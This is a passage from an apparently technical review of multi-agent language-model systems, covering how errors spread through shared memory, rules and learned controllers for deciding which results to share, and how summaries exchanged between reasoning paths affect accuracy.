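In the example with five fully connected agents, one agent works with the false claim in the first round. On average, 2.5 agents do so in the second round, 3.9 in the third and 4.6 in the fourth. A correction after the first round affects only one agent's work for that round. After four rounds, it affects an average of 12 of the 20 rounds of work that the agents have done between them. If they have to redo all of that work, they may lose more time than sharing had saved.

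Errors also become harder to recognize as agents build on them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that turned company filings into reports. In their example, Boeing's costs of $63.1 billion became $71.2 billion in the first agent's output. The second agent used the wrong figure to calculate a yearly increase of 8.3%, and the third wrote about cost pressure and supply chain problems. The fourth reviewed the text without access to the filing and approved it. To find the mistake, a reader then had to question an explanation as well as a number. A summary written for a shared memory can hide an error in a similar way.

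GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the source. It caught 72% of the planted errors in the first agent's output, 60% in the second's, 53% in the third's and 51% in the final report. Even the detection rate of a program that compared the numbers with the source material dropped from 92% to 67%. Both rates fell most at the first handover, when raw figures turned into calculations.

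In a separate run of the chain without any checks, 60.7% of the errors survived into the report. A check at the end left 58.4%, while checks with corrections after every agent left 16.2%. This comparison understates how well late checking could work, because no agent was left to correct the errors that the final check reported. Sending the report back for correction would probably leave fewer errors, but it would take longer.

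### Chains in which errors shrink

In other experiments, passing text from agent to agent reduced the number of errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers and then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into single claims and used reference facts and a language model's judgement to give each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more unsupported content.

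In the 250 three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall because later agents also remove or alter true statements. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and classed 35% as corrected and 19% as weakened. Another 21% were errors that survived unchanged, and 7% were errors that got worse. The next agent deleted 11% of the claims, and in 4% of cases it "corrected" a claim that had been right. Deleting a claim can lower the hallucination score whether or not the claim was true.

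Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 wrote the first answers and LLaMA-3-70B the third, so the scores by model match the scores by position. A separate test covered all six orders of the three models. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when GPT-5.3 answered first. Coming last therefore lowered its score by 0.08 to 0.09, a little over half of the original drop. Some of that reduction may not need a second agent, since a model that revised its own answer reached 0.371.

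This result can hold even when a planted error reaches every agent, because the two experiments measured different things. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, four of them false. Later agents correct three of the false claims, but every later agent repeats the fourth. The share of false claims drops from 40% to 10%, while coverage of the remaining one is 100%. Jamshidi and colleagues measured something like the first number, and Xie and colleagues measured something like the second.

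The type of error matters too. A model can recognize a false statement about photosynthesis from what it learned in training, but it can't use its training to check whether a team's data source has moved. The same is true of most of what parallel agents would share, such as the contents of a file or the result of a calculation. The misread savings figure looks plausible to anyone who hasn't opened the table. For entries like this, the spread that Xie and colleagues saw is probably the better guide, even though planting the notice in an agent's instructions made it stronger.

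Whether an exchange helps also depends on how many agents start out wrong. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a false passage to one, two or all of three agents, none of which was trying to deceive the others. They compared voting after a discussion with voting on three separate answers. When one agent had read the passage, discussion was never significantly better, and on moral questions it did 7 to 12 percentage points worse. When two or all three had read it, discussion beat the separate vote by up to 24 points, though one of the three models benefited on only some of the tasks.

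A vote already overrules a single wrong agent, so discussion mainly gives that agent a chance to convince the others. If most agents start out wrong, the vote usually fails anyway, so discussion can help more. The misled agents dissented much more often than other agents, but agents who disagreed with them adopted their answers no more often than those of any other dissenter. This suggests that sharing conclusions is riskiest for parallel teams on tasks where they are mostly right and their mistakes are scattered.

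### Shared and separate contexts

An earlier theoretical comparison favours shared context, but largely because of its assumptions. Helmi (2025), in *Modeling Response Consistency in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared one agent that keeps several topics in a single context with several agents that each keep their own topic and ask each other for the rest. Statements arrive at random, at a rate of λ per topic. A share r of them is wrong, and the memory reaches back over a time M. For two equally busy topics whose errors don't affect each other, the consistency index is

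shared: (1 − e^(−2λM)) × (1 − r × e^(−2λM))

separate: [(1 − e^(−λM)) × (1 − r × e^(−λM))]²

If λM = 1 and half of all statements are wrong, the index is 0.81 for the shared context and 0.27 for the separate ones. Doubling the memory length raises these values to 0.97 and 0.65.

The separate contexts score badly partly because the formula multiplies their scores, so each additional topic lowers the total. The shared index moves towards 1 as statements are added, even if half of them are false. It also has no penalty for an overfull context, although Helmi names overflow as the main weakness of sharing. A user therefore can't conclude from a high index that the answers are right. Helmi also didn't test the formulas on real agents.

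In the response-time formulas, searching a context takes a × log(1 + M), and separate agents need an additional b × N to query N others, where a and b are constants. Separate agents are therefore always slower when memory is equal. A common memory can reduce the extra time, because a worker can look up a result without interrupting the agent that produced it. But the formulas leave out the time agents spend on the work itself, which is where parallel teams make most of their time savings.

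## Deciding which results enter the shared memory

Whether it pays to reuse a result depends on how often such results are right and on what happens when they aren't. A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, turns this into an admission rule. Suppose a worker has a result that is right with probability p. A reader who relies on it saves b seconds if it is right and loses c seconds if it is wrong, and reading it takes r seconds either way. The reader's average gain is

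p × b − (1 − p) × c − r

which is positive when

p > (c + r) / (b + c)

If a right result saves 60 seconds, a wrong one wastes 240, and reading takes 6, the admission threshold is 246/300 = 0.82. A result that is right 90% of the time then saves a reader 24 seconds on average, and one that is right 80% of the time loses 6 seconds. The threshold is high mainly because errors waste so much time, and it would be 0.10 if a wrong result wasted only the reading time.

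The formula assumes that everyone who reads an entry also needs it. If only a share q of the readers do, the others still spend the reading time, and the threshold rises to

(c + r/q) / (b + c)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.84 if half the readers need the entry and 0.90 if a fifth do. If only a tenth need it, the threshold reaches 1, so even a result that is certainly right isn't worth sharing.

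### What the threshold leaves out

The most important omission is the loss of independent answers. Suppose the final answer to a yes-or-no question depends on one intermediate result, and each of three teams would independently get that result right 90% of the time. A majority vote would then be wrong 2.8% of the time. If the first team shares its result and the other two copy it, all three are right or wrong together, and the vote is wrong 10% of the time, even though the result's 0.90 chance of being right is above the threshold of 0.82. The loss would be smaller for real models, because their errors are correlated even without sharing.

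The formula also includes only the time lost to errors. A reader who never notices an error may lose no time and give a wrong answer. One way to account for this is to add to c the time the user would wait to avoid a wrong answer, multiplied by the chance that a wrong entry leads to one. If that chance is half and the user would wait 20 minutes, c rises by 600 seconds to 840, and the threshold becomes 846/900 = 0.94.

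None of the numbers in the formula is fixed or easy to know. An agent can only estimate p, and c grows as other agents build on the error. The saving b shrinks as the other teams get closer to finding the result themselves, so sharing a file's location can save them a minute at step 2 but nothing at step 20.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Heuristics* that a memory system should treat each change as a decision under uncertainty. One component proposes additions and another proposes deletions, each with an estimate of the change's long-term value and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A final component weighs value against uncertainty and can veto a change that is both uncertain and hard to undo. The framework sets up the problem but is not a tested algorithm, and it does not specify how to obtain the estimates.

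### True results can also be clutter

Parallel SAT solvers show how much of the problem remains when every shared result is true. A SAT solver receives a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". It must find true or false values for the variables that satisfy every clause, or prove that none exist. The solver tries values until it reaches a contradiction, then derives a new clause that rules out the combination responsible. This learned clause follows from the original formula, so any other solver working on the same formula can use it without checking. In the threshold, p is therefore 1 and c is 0.

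Parallel SAT solvers can't share every clause they learn. Ehlers and Nowotka, in *Tuning Parallel SAT Solvers*, point out that a solver uses many of its learned clauses only once, and that keeping them all slows it down without any benefit. If solvers shared everything, each would also have to process all the others' clauses.

Solvers usually choose which clauses to share by length, because each additional variable halves the fraction of combinations that a clause rules out. A clause with two variables rules out a quarter of them, and a clause with eight rules out 1 in 256. ManySAT, an early parallel system, ran four solvers that exchanged all clauses of up to eight variables. Hamadi, Jabbour and Sais (2009), in *Control-based Clause Sharing in Parallel SAT Solving*, found that sharing gradually declined under this fixed limit because the learned clauses got longer as the search went on.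 On one family of industrial problems, the proportion of learned clauses short enough to share fell from almost 17% to below 4%.

One version of ManySAT replaces the fixed limit on the length of shared clauses with one that adjusts itself. Each solver counts the clauses it receives while it reaches 10,000 contradictions. If it receives fewer than 5,000, it raises the length limit e by 8/e, and if it receives more, it lowers the limit by an eighth. A limit of 8 would move to 9 or 7. ManySAT solved 86 of 100 industrial problems with the adjustable limit and 83 with the fixed one.

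A third version also considered whether a clause's variables had recently been involved in the receiving solver's contradictions. It solved 89 problems but took longer on some of the easier ones. Hamadi and colleagues think it focused the solvers on related parts of the search, while easier problems benefit more from variety. Sharing can therefore make workers too similar even when all the shared results are correct.

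The newer solver described in *MallobSat* (Schreiber and Sanders, 2024) limits the total volume of shared clauses instead of setting a standard for each clause. Learned clauses fill the limited space in order of length, shortest first. The space grows more slowly than the number of solvers, so admission gets stricter as the system gets bigger. When Schreiber and Sanders doubled the solvers from 1,536 to 3,072, the shared volume grew by only 31%, and the average length of a shared clause fell slightly, from 7.5 to 7.3.

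With sharing under this limit, the system solved 337 of 400 competition problems, compared with 261 when the solvers shared nothing. It ran on 3,072 processor cores with five minutes per problem. Nearly all of the gain came from problems with no solution, where the solvers have to rule out every combination.

Length is only a rough guide to a clause's usefulness. Schreiber and Sanders tried a new way of storing clauses before sending them, which lowered the average length of shared clauses from 6.5 to 5.7, but performance got slightly worse. They suspect that clauses with a single variable, which rank highest, sometimes arrive in such numbers that they crowd out the rest.

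Another common measure counts the separate decisions that led to a contradiction. It works well inside one solver, but it depends on that solver's state at the time, so Schreiber and Sanders use it only to break ties. A worker's own rating of a result may be a poor guide to its usefulness to other workers.

The solver Syrup exports a clause only after encountering it twice. In the experiment shown in the VTSA School's *SAT* (2021) slides, 34% of learned clauses passed this test. A team of agents could use a similar rule and share a result only after relying on it in its own later work. This would keep out many dead ends, but other teams would wait longer for good results.

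### A controller that learns what to share

Agent steps have no measure comparable to clause length, so Fioresi and colleagues trained a small model, called the controller, to decide which steps to share, based on how whole runs turned out. In their system, Learning to Share, each step consists of the orchestrator's instruction and the agent's output. After every step, a language model adds a summary of 15 to 20 words, which takes about 750 tokens for an output of 2,000 characters. The controller then decides whether the step enters the shared memory.

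If the answer is yes, the summary and the raw output enter the memory bank together. Orchestrators see only the summaries until they select an entry, so the reading cost r stays low for teams that don't need the result.

The controller is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It receives each text as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, rather than word by word. An unmodified copy of the same model produces these vectors, and small trained layers convert them into a form that the controller accepts. The input covers the question, all the summaries already in memory, and the new step's instruction, summary and output, so the controller can take into account whether the memory already holds a similar result.

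The controller is fast because it works with vectors, and it uses only about 0.2% of total running time. The drawback is that a single wrong figure in a long output probably changes the vector very little.

One GAIA question asked for the distance between the first two atoms listed in a protein's data file. Team 2 opened the file, and the controller admitted the step, so the other teams could see that the file was the right one without opening it again. The controller rejected the error message from the World Bank example. Both decisions are sensible, but a much simpler rule that admits successful steps and rejects failed ones would have led to the same decisions. Fioresi and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

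### How the controller learns

Nobody can say for certain which steps the controller should have admitted, so its training signal comes from the end of the run. The reward is

R = score of the combined final answer + score of the first team's answer

The second term is the score of whichever team finishes first. Fioresi and colleagues weighted the two terms equally, and each lies between 0 and 1. Neither term measures time, although the researchers describe the reward as reflecting early convergence. A run that takes twice as long gets the same reward if its answers are as good.

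Hard questions give low rewards whatever the controller does, so the training method runs each question five times and compares the runs with one another. A run's advantage is its reward minus the average of the five rewards, divided by their standard deviation. If the rewards are 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are about 1.1, 1.1, 0, −1.1 and −1.1. Training then makes every decision in the first two runs more likely and every decision in the last two less likely, including decisions that made no difference.

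A usage bonus makes the signal more specific. It raises the advantage of a step if an orchestrator selected the resulting entry and the run earned a reward above zero. A penalty on admitting works in the other direction. For each decision, training minimizes

−A × log(probability of the decision made) + λ × (probability of admitting)

where A includes any bonus and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all five runs fail, every advantage is zero and there is no bonus, so only the penalty has an effect, and the controller learns to admit less.

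The controller's training used the 33 development tasks of AssistantBench, with five runs per task in each of five rounds, or 825 runs in total. The agents stayed unchanged. The training included no GAIA tasks, so the GAIA results also show whether the controller works on new kinds of questions.

### Four admission policies compared

Fioresi and colleagues compared three teams of GPT-5.1 agents under four policies for admitting results to the shared memory. Under one policy, a language model decided what to admit by following a prompt, without special training.

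| Admission policy | AssistantBench score | AssistantBench time | GAIA score | GAIA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared memory | 24.0% | 1,389 s | 47.9% | 1,005 s |
| Admit every step | 23.0% | 784 s | 44.2% | 967 s |
| Prompted language model | 25.7% | 856 s | 45.8% | 853 s |
| Learned controller | 26.7% | 882 s | 49.1% | 792 s |

On AssistantBench, speed and accuracy conflict to some extent. Admitting every result was fastest, but the learned controller scored 3.7 points higher and took 98 seconds longer. On GAIA, the learned controller was both the fastest and the most accurate. Admitting every result saved only 38 seconds compared with no memory and scored 3.7 points lower. This fits the idea that clutter in the memory slows the agents down as well as making them less accurate.

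Compared with no memory, the learned controller cut the time by 36.5% on AssistantBench and by about 21% on GAIA. Fioresi and colleagues print larger savings, 44.6% and 25.1%, because they divide the difference by the average of the two times instead of by the original time. (They also give two slightly different GAIA times for the learned controller, 781 and 792 seconds.)

These savings are relative to three teams that all run to the end. A single team is often a more natural comparison for a user who wants a quick answer:

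| Model and test set | One team | Three teams, no memory | Three teams, learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, AssistantBench | 21.7%, 724 s | 24.0%, 1,389 s | 26.7%, 882 s |
| GPT-5.1, GAIA | 37.5%, 815 s | 47.9%, 1,005 s | 49.1%, 792 s |
| Qwen3-32B, AssistantBench | 13.4%, 1,084 s | 14.7%, 2,239 s | 20.3%, 1,479 s |
| Qwen3-32B, GAIA | 22.5%, 758 s | 24.8%, 1,569 s | 30.4%, 892 s |

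In three of the four cases, one team finished sooner than three teams with the learned controller. On AssistantBench with GPT-5.1, the three teams took 22% longer than one team and scored five points higher. Sharing mostly removed the extra waiting that comes with running several teams, but it didn't make them much faster than one team, and they still cost more to run. The comparison leaves out stopping at the first answer, which made M1-Parallel faster than a single team.

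### Team counts, summaries and who decides

Fioresi and colleagues also varied the number of teams on GAIA without retraining the controller. They don't name the model for this test, but judging by the scores, it seems to be Qwen3-32B.

| Teams | No memory | Learned controller | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0%, 1,161 s | 28.5%, 828 s | 29% |
| 5 | 25.4%, 2,034 s | 31.6%, 1,234 s | 39% |
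| 10 | 22.4%, 3,411 s | 29.1%, 2,521 s | 26% |

Sharing helped whatever the number of teams, but ten teams were slower and less accurate than five, with or without sharing. Without shared memory, ten teams took almost three times as long as two. Some of the slowdown comes from waiting for the slowest team. The teams probably also competed for the single graphics processor that the experiments ran on. If so, when one team skips a step, the others also speed up, and sharing would save less time on hardware with room for every team.

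Summary length made little difference. With Qwen3-32B on GAIA, summaries of 15 to 20 words gave 30.4% accuracy in 892 seconds, and summaries of 45 to 50 words gave 29.7% in 916 seconds. The gap in accuracy is about one task.

In another test, the orchestrator, which has the most information about its own team's work, decided what to admit from it. It scored 27.9%, compared with 26.8% for a prompted model that saw only the current step and 30.4% for the learned controller. It was also the slowest of the three, at 1,108 seconds, because it had to process its long context for every decision. Fioresi and colleagues suspect that an orchestrator focuses on solving the task its own way, while the controller's training rewards usefulness to any team. Judging a clause by the state of the solver that learned it has a similar problem. The accuracy differences amount to only two to six tasks, however,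 so the extra time is the clearer result.

### Why the learned controller did better

On AssistantBench, the learned controller admitted 84.9% of all steps, while the prompted model admitted 44.4%. The prompted model was stricter but did not do better, so either it matters which steps a rule rejects, not just how many, or the differences are partly due to chance.

The data on how often teams used the entries don't settle this. Orchestrators later selected 25.8% of the entries when the system admitted everything, 22.2% with the learned controller, and 18.0% with the prompted model. Both filters lowered this share, though a filter that mainly removed entries nobody wanted should have raised it. The learned controller may have removed entries that orchestrators would have selected and then been misled by. Testing this would require tracking how readers used individual entries.

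With the learned controller, 69% of the selected entries went to a different team. In the other 31% of cases, a team reused its own earlier work, so part of the benefit may come from giving each team a record of its own results rather than from sharing. Comparing the shared memory with a private memory for each team would show how much.

Removing parts of the training objective made the controller admit more. These tests used GAIA and GPT-5.1:

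| Training | Steps admitted | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 84.9% | 49.1% | 792 s |
| No usage bonus | 89.5% | 47.7% | 925 s |
| No penalty on admitting | 98.9% | 47.4% | 983 s |

As expected, the two weaker versions took longer than the full one, by 17% and 24%. The scores differ by less than three tasks. The last row also gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. A controller that admits 98.9% of steps behaves almost like a rule that admits them all, and the two took nearly the same time (983 and 967 seconds), but they scored 47.4% and 44.2%. Unless the few rejected steps were unusually harmful, chance alone can produce a gap of three points.

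The learned controller's lead over admitting everything on GAIA is 4.9 points, or 8 of 165 tasks. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.491 × 0.509/165 + 0.442 × 0.558/165) = 0.055

or 5.5 points, which is more than the difference itself. Both rules ran on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive. Even then, a lead of eight tasks would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two rules gave different results on no more than 12 tasks, with the learned rule ahead by 10 to 2. Since agents' results vary from run to run, the rules probably disagreed on more tasks than that.

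There is better evidence that learned sharing beats no sharing. It was faster and more accurate in all four comparisons with three teams, and again with two, five and ten teams. On GAIA with GPT-5.1, it solved only two more tasks than no sharing, but chance is unlikely to explain why every comparison favored it. It is less certain how much the learning itself adds, because Fioresi and colleagues made only two comparisons between the learned controller and admitting everything.

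### Useful is not the same as true

The controller's training includes no direct signal of whether an entry is correct. The usage bonus goes to any entry that an orchestrator selects in a run with some success. For example, if one team posts a wrong figure, a second team selects it and fails, and a third ignores it and finds the right answer, the wrong figure still earns the bonus as long as the final answer is right. False entries should cause failures more often than true ones, so the controller gets some indirect information about truth, but only from features it can recognize in its vectors. It can learn that error messages are rarely useful, for instance, but can hardly learn that a savings figure comes from the wrong column.

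The controller also can't delete or revise entries. If a team finds that its earlier entry was wrong, it can post a correction, but the original stays in memory next to it. The memory lasts only for one task, which limits the damage.

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that can also merge and forget entries. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each type of situation. After every task, the controller raises or lowers the values of the actions it took, depending on whether the agent succeeded and how quickly. With GPT-4.1-mini, adding the controller to an existing memory system raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 points and reduced the number of tokens read by 11% to 24%.

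These gains come from all of the controller's actions, including choosing how much to retrieve. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also undervalues forgetting, because removing an entry may help only in later tasks and the update is based only on the current one. Their agents solved one task after another, so parallel teams might respond differently. If one team's controller removes an entry that another team is using, the second team could do worse.

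### An explicit scoring rule

A learned controller gives no reasons for its decisions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, propose a rule, called A-MAC, whose parts a developer can inspect. It gives each candidate five scores between 0 and 1:

- Utility is a language model's rating of how useful the information will be later.
- Confidence measures how closely the candidate's wording matches something said earlier in the conversation. The measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.
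- Novelty is 1 minus the similarity to the closest entry already in memory.
- Recency starts at 1 and halves about every 69 hours.
- Type prior depends on the kind of information. Simple rules give lasting facts, such as a person's preferences, a higher score than passing states.

The total is a weighted average of the five, and a candidate enters the memory if its total reaches a threshold. The weights and the threshold of 0.55 came from a search over settings, using labelled examples. When a new candidate closely resembles an existing entry but differs in content, the rule merges the two if the new one scores higher. In the printed algorithm, a new candidate with a lower score becomes a separate entry, so the memory can hold both versions.

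Zhang and colleagues tested A-MAC on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, and not on parallel workers. They measured how well its decisions agreed with labels that marked which candidates deserved a place in memory. Precision is the share of admitted candidates that deserved it, and recall is the share of deserving candidates that the rule admitted. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The rates for different thresholds correspond to 36 deserving candidates out of 100:

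| Threshold | Admitted | Deserving among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 36 | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.529 |
| 0.50 | 93 | 35 | 0.376 | 0.972 | 0.543 |
| 0.55 | 83 | 34 | 0.410 | 0.944 | 0.571 |
| 0.60 | 76 | 30 | 0.395 | 0.833 | 0.536 |
| 0.65 | 57 | 21 | 0.368 | 0.583 | 0.452 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 16 | 0.381 | 0.444 | 0.410 |

At a threshold of 0.55, the rule rejects 17 candidates, 15 of them undeserving. Raising the threshold to 0.70 rejects another 41, but 18 of these are deserving, so above 0.55 the score separates deserving from undeserving candidates no better than chance. The rule can filter out some obviously undeserving candidates, but more than half of those it admits are still undeserving.

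On the test data, A-MAC reached an F1 score of 0.583, compared with 0.541 for A-mem, a system that relies on a language model for the whole decision. A-MAC was also faster, taking 2.6 seconds per candidate compared with 3.8. Its advantage in F1 is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues also report separate scores of 0.482 for the test set's personal conversations and 0.338 for its professional ones. An F1 score for both groups together must lie between those two, so 0.583 can't come from the same set of decisions.

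Removing the type prior lowered F1 by 0.107, to 0.476, by far the largest drop from removing any single factor. Removing novelty lowered it by 0.028, utility by 0.023, confidence by 0.015 and recency by 0.013. The type prior takes only 14 milliseconds per candidate, while the language model's utility rating took up 98% of the time. For parallel agents, a type rule might favour file locations and extracted data over error messages and unfinished code, and it would be easy to test against the learned controller.

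Other parts of A-MAC would need changes before parallel teams could use it. Recency hardly matters in a 15-minute task, since a result's recency score would still be above 0.99 at the end. The utility rating would add more than a minute to a team's 30 steps if the team had to wait for it each time. Because the rule adds up its scores, a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a candidate with no support at all still gets in if its other four scores average 0.7. A separate minimum for confidence would keep such candidates out. Under the threshold formula, a result that is certainly wrong is never worth admitting, however useful it would be if it were right.

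Even such a minimum wouldn't keep out the misread savings figure. The 33% appears in the World Bank's table next to the right country, but for the wrong year. Because the confidence score is based on how closely an entry's wording matches the source, an entry that quotes the figure would still score high.

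## Summaries, and which worker reads them

After a result passes the admission rule, the system must still determine how much of it to show the other workers. The raw record of a step can run to thousands of tokens of code, web text and abandoned ideas. A summary removes most of that clutter, but also much of what the other workers would need to notice a mistake.

Short entries can greatly reduce the number of tokens a model uses. In *Share More, Search Less*, a model condensed earlier attempts at problems from the HMMT mathematics contest into short findings, and the system removed duplicates. New attempts at the same problems then started with a random part of this list. On average, an attempt used 26,714 tokens without any findings, 16,805 with a fifth of the list, and 11,924 with four fifths. Some of the findings probably came close to giving away the answer, whereas workers that share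 while still searching have less to offer one another.

Writing the findings also takes time. When 64 workers running a small Qwen3 model shared findings during the search, extracting them and removing duplicates took 67 of the roughly 400 seconds spent on each problem.

A summary can omit details that readers need to catch a mistake. Suppose a team in the World Bank example writes a program that leaves out every country with a missing year and reads one column too far to the left. The team posts the summary "nine countries had savings above 35% in every year". Without the figures, readers can't notice that the series starts in 2000. They also can't tell which file and column to open, that nobody checked the list, or that it holds only if a missing year counts as a failure. Someone with the full output might have spotted the column heading, but someone with only the summary has to accept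 it or redo the work.

### Sending summaries or listing headlines

A system can paste summaries into every worker's context, or it can list short headlines and let workers open the full entries they want, as Learning to Share does. If s is the length of a summary, h the length of a headline, f the length of the full entry and q the chance that a reader opens it, a reader takes in

sent summary: s tokens

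headline: h + q × f tokens, on average

If a summary is 256 tokens, a headline 25 and a full entry 1,000, workers read less with headlines than with summaries as long as they open fewer than 23% of the entries. Headlines also keep the full evidence available. But opening an entry takes an extra step, and a worker may not recognize from twenty words that it needs the entry. A summary that is sent out reaches workers who would never have asked for it, which helps if it is right and does harm if it is wrong.

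Sending results to workers suits mathematical reasoning, where each worker writes one long text and has no natural point at which to look something up. How many results to send seems to depend on the form they take. In *Share More, Search Less*, accuracy generally rose as the system gave every worker more findings, up to 512 at a time. The findings were listed singly and without duplicates, so each could add something new.

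Removing too many similar findings can lower accuracy, though. The system compared the findings' vectors and dropped any finding whose similarity to an earlier one reached a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, single attempts were right 66.8% of the time on the 2025 HMMT problems. That figure was 62.6% with a threshold of 0.65, which also drops findings that are merely related.

### Choosing whose summaries to read

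In LeaP, the method from *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, each worker (a reasoning path) receives only a few of the other workers' summaries. After every T tokens (about 4,000 in several of the tests), each worker writes a summary of at most 256 tokens, starting with a phrase such as "In short, my current conclusions are that". The system then inserts k summaries from other workers into each worker's reasoning before it continues.

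To choose the k summaries, LeaP compares texts character by character:

similarity(sᵢ, sⱼ) = 1 − D(sᵢ, sⱼ) / max(|sᵢ|, |sⱼ|)

Here |sᵢ| is the length of summary i, and D is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A path receives the k most similar summaries, the k least similar, or half of each. The rule compares spelling, not meaning, so contradictory summaries can score as very similar. For example, "The answer is 480" and "The answer is 80" differ by one character out of 17, which gives a similarity of 0.94.

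The researchers tested three open models on two years of the AIME, ten problems from another mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. R1-7B and R1-14B are much smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and were trained on its output. The table gives Pass@1 in percent, averaged over the four test sets, first for k = 2 and then for k = 4.

| Model | No exchange | Most similar | Half of each | Random | Least similar |
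|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 43.4 | 46.0 / 47.1 | 47.5 / 48.7 | 47.6 / 48.9 | 48.4 / 49.9 |
| R1-14B | 53.4 | 57.2 / 59.1 | 58.1 / 59.7 | 57.3 / 59.6 | 56.6 / 59.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.4 | 69.2 / 71.0 | 69.7 / 71.0 | 70.0 / 71.8 | 71.4 / 72.0 |

Every form of exchange scored higher than no exchange, by 1.8 to 6.5 points. The choice of summaries mattered much less. With four summaries, random selection came within about a point of the best rule for all three models, as one would expect if spelling is a poor guide to content. The averages also give the ten-problem set as much weight as the 198 science questions, so one-point differences between rules mean little.

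R1-14B did best on the 2024 AIME with four summaries, and its accuracy fell and fluctuated as the number rose to 16. Sixteen summaries can take up 4,096 tokens per exchange, a quarter of the 16,384 tokens the model could use for a whole answer. The summaries are progress reports that may largely repeat each other, unlike the findings in *Share More, Search Less*.

A majority vote alone gave most of the benefit of sharing on the AIME, but not on GPQA. On GPQA, sharing four summaries, two similar and two dissimilar, raised the accuracy of a vote over eight attempts from 50.0% to 60.1% for R1-7B, from 55.1% to 61.1% for R1-14B and from 60.6% to 68.2% for QwQ-32B, or 12 to 20 more questions answered correctly. The researchers attribute the larger gain to the mix of factual knowledge and reasoning that GPQA requires. A fact that appears in only one path can reach the others through a summary,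 whereas in a vote that path would be outvoted.

### Recovering from a bad start

The researchers built LeaP because they found that models rarely recover from a poor opening. They had each model answer the 2024 AIME problems 32 times and picked ten wrong responses, each to a different problem that the model sometimes solved. They kept the first 15% of each response and had the model continue it 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started from scratch. For R1-14B, LeaP cut this gap from 19.88 to 7.81 points. After good openings, LeaP raised the same model's accuracy from 74.4% to 87.5%.

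A second test came closer to the conditions of a badly contaminated memory. For each of ten problems, the researchers gave R1-14B a set of 16 openings, twice as long as those in the first test, and varied how many came from correct responses. When none did, paths working alone were right 28.8% of the time and paths with LeaP 41.9%. When 43% did, paths with LeaP did better than paths working alone with openings taken only from correct responses.

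The researchers conclude that LeaP still works when most peers are wrong, but they controlled only how each path began, not the content of the summaries. More than a quarter of the paths that ran alone recovered from a bad start, so some summaries were probably correct by the time other paths read them. A path on the wrong track can also report a correct intermediate result.

### Whether readers reject wrong messages

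A rise in average accuracy doesn't prove that readers reject what is wrong. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) separates two abilities. *Resistance* is the rate at which a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and *receptivity* is the rate at which it accepts a correct answer after making a mistake. If a share a of the readers is right beforehand and a share w of the messages is wrong, accuracy changes by roughly

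(1 − w) × (1 − a) × receptivity − w × a × (1 − resistance)

Suppose receptivity is 50% and resistance is 80%, so correct messages fix half of the readers who were wrong, and wrong messages mislead a fifth of the readers who were right. If 29% of readers start out right, as in LeaP's test with only bad openings, sharing raises accuracy until 86% of the messages are wrong. If 90% start out right, sharing stops helping once 22% of the messages are wrong. LeaP could therefore show a gain on bad openings even if its readers were quite easy to mislead.

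There is a little direct evidence that reading peers' summaries doesn't mislead a path. On one AIME problem, 13 of QwQ-32B's 32 paths went from wrong to right after the exchange, and none went from right to wrong. Across the whole contest, GPT-4o judged that paths changed course after reading their peers in 13% of cases after 4,000 tokens, 18% after 8,000 and only 6% after 24,000. Some of the apparent resistance to wrong summaries may therefore come from paths making little use of what they read, especially late in the work.

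That also makes early summaries more useful. When R1-14B paths exchanged summaries only once, their accuracy was 66.3% if they did so after 2,000 tokens, 69.5% after 4,000, and 65.3% after 12,000, compared with 64.5% without any exchange. The paths probably had little to report at 2,000 tokens, and by 12,000 most had settled on an approach.

LeaP's setting helps the path reading the summaries in two ways. A path can often check a mathematical claim by working it through, which it can't do with a figure from a file it hasn't opened. In the printed examples, LeaP also follows the summaries with a sentence that has the path check whether its peers' conclusions differ from its own. Such a prompt can have a large effect. In *Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026), Gemini models answered medical questions after reading wrong answers from peers. On one set of hard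 questions, they adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time without any framing and 12% of the time when the prompt called for critical review. But in the tests by Gong and colleagues, even an explicit instruction to prioritise the evidence didn't help, so prompts are not a dependable safeguard.

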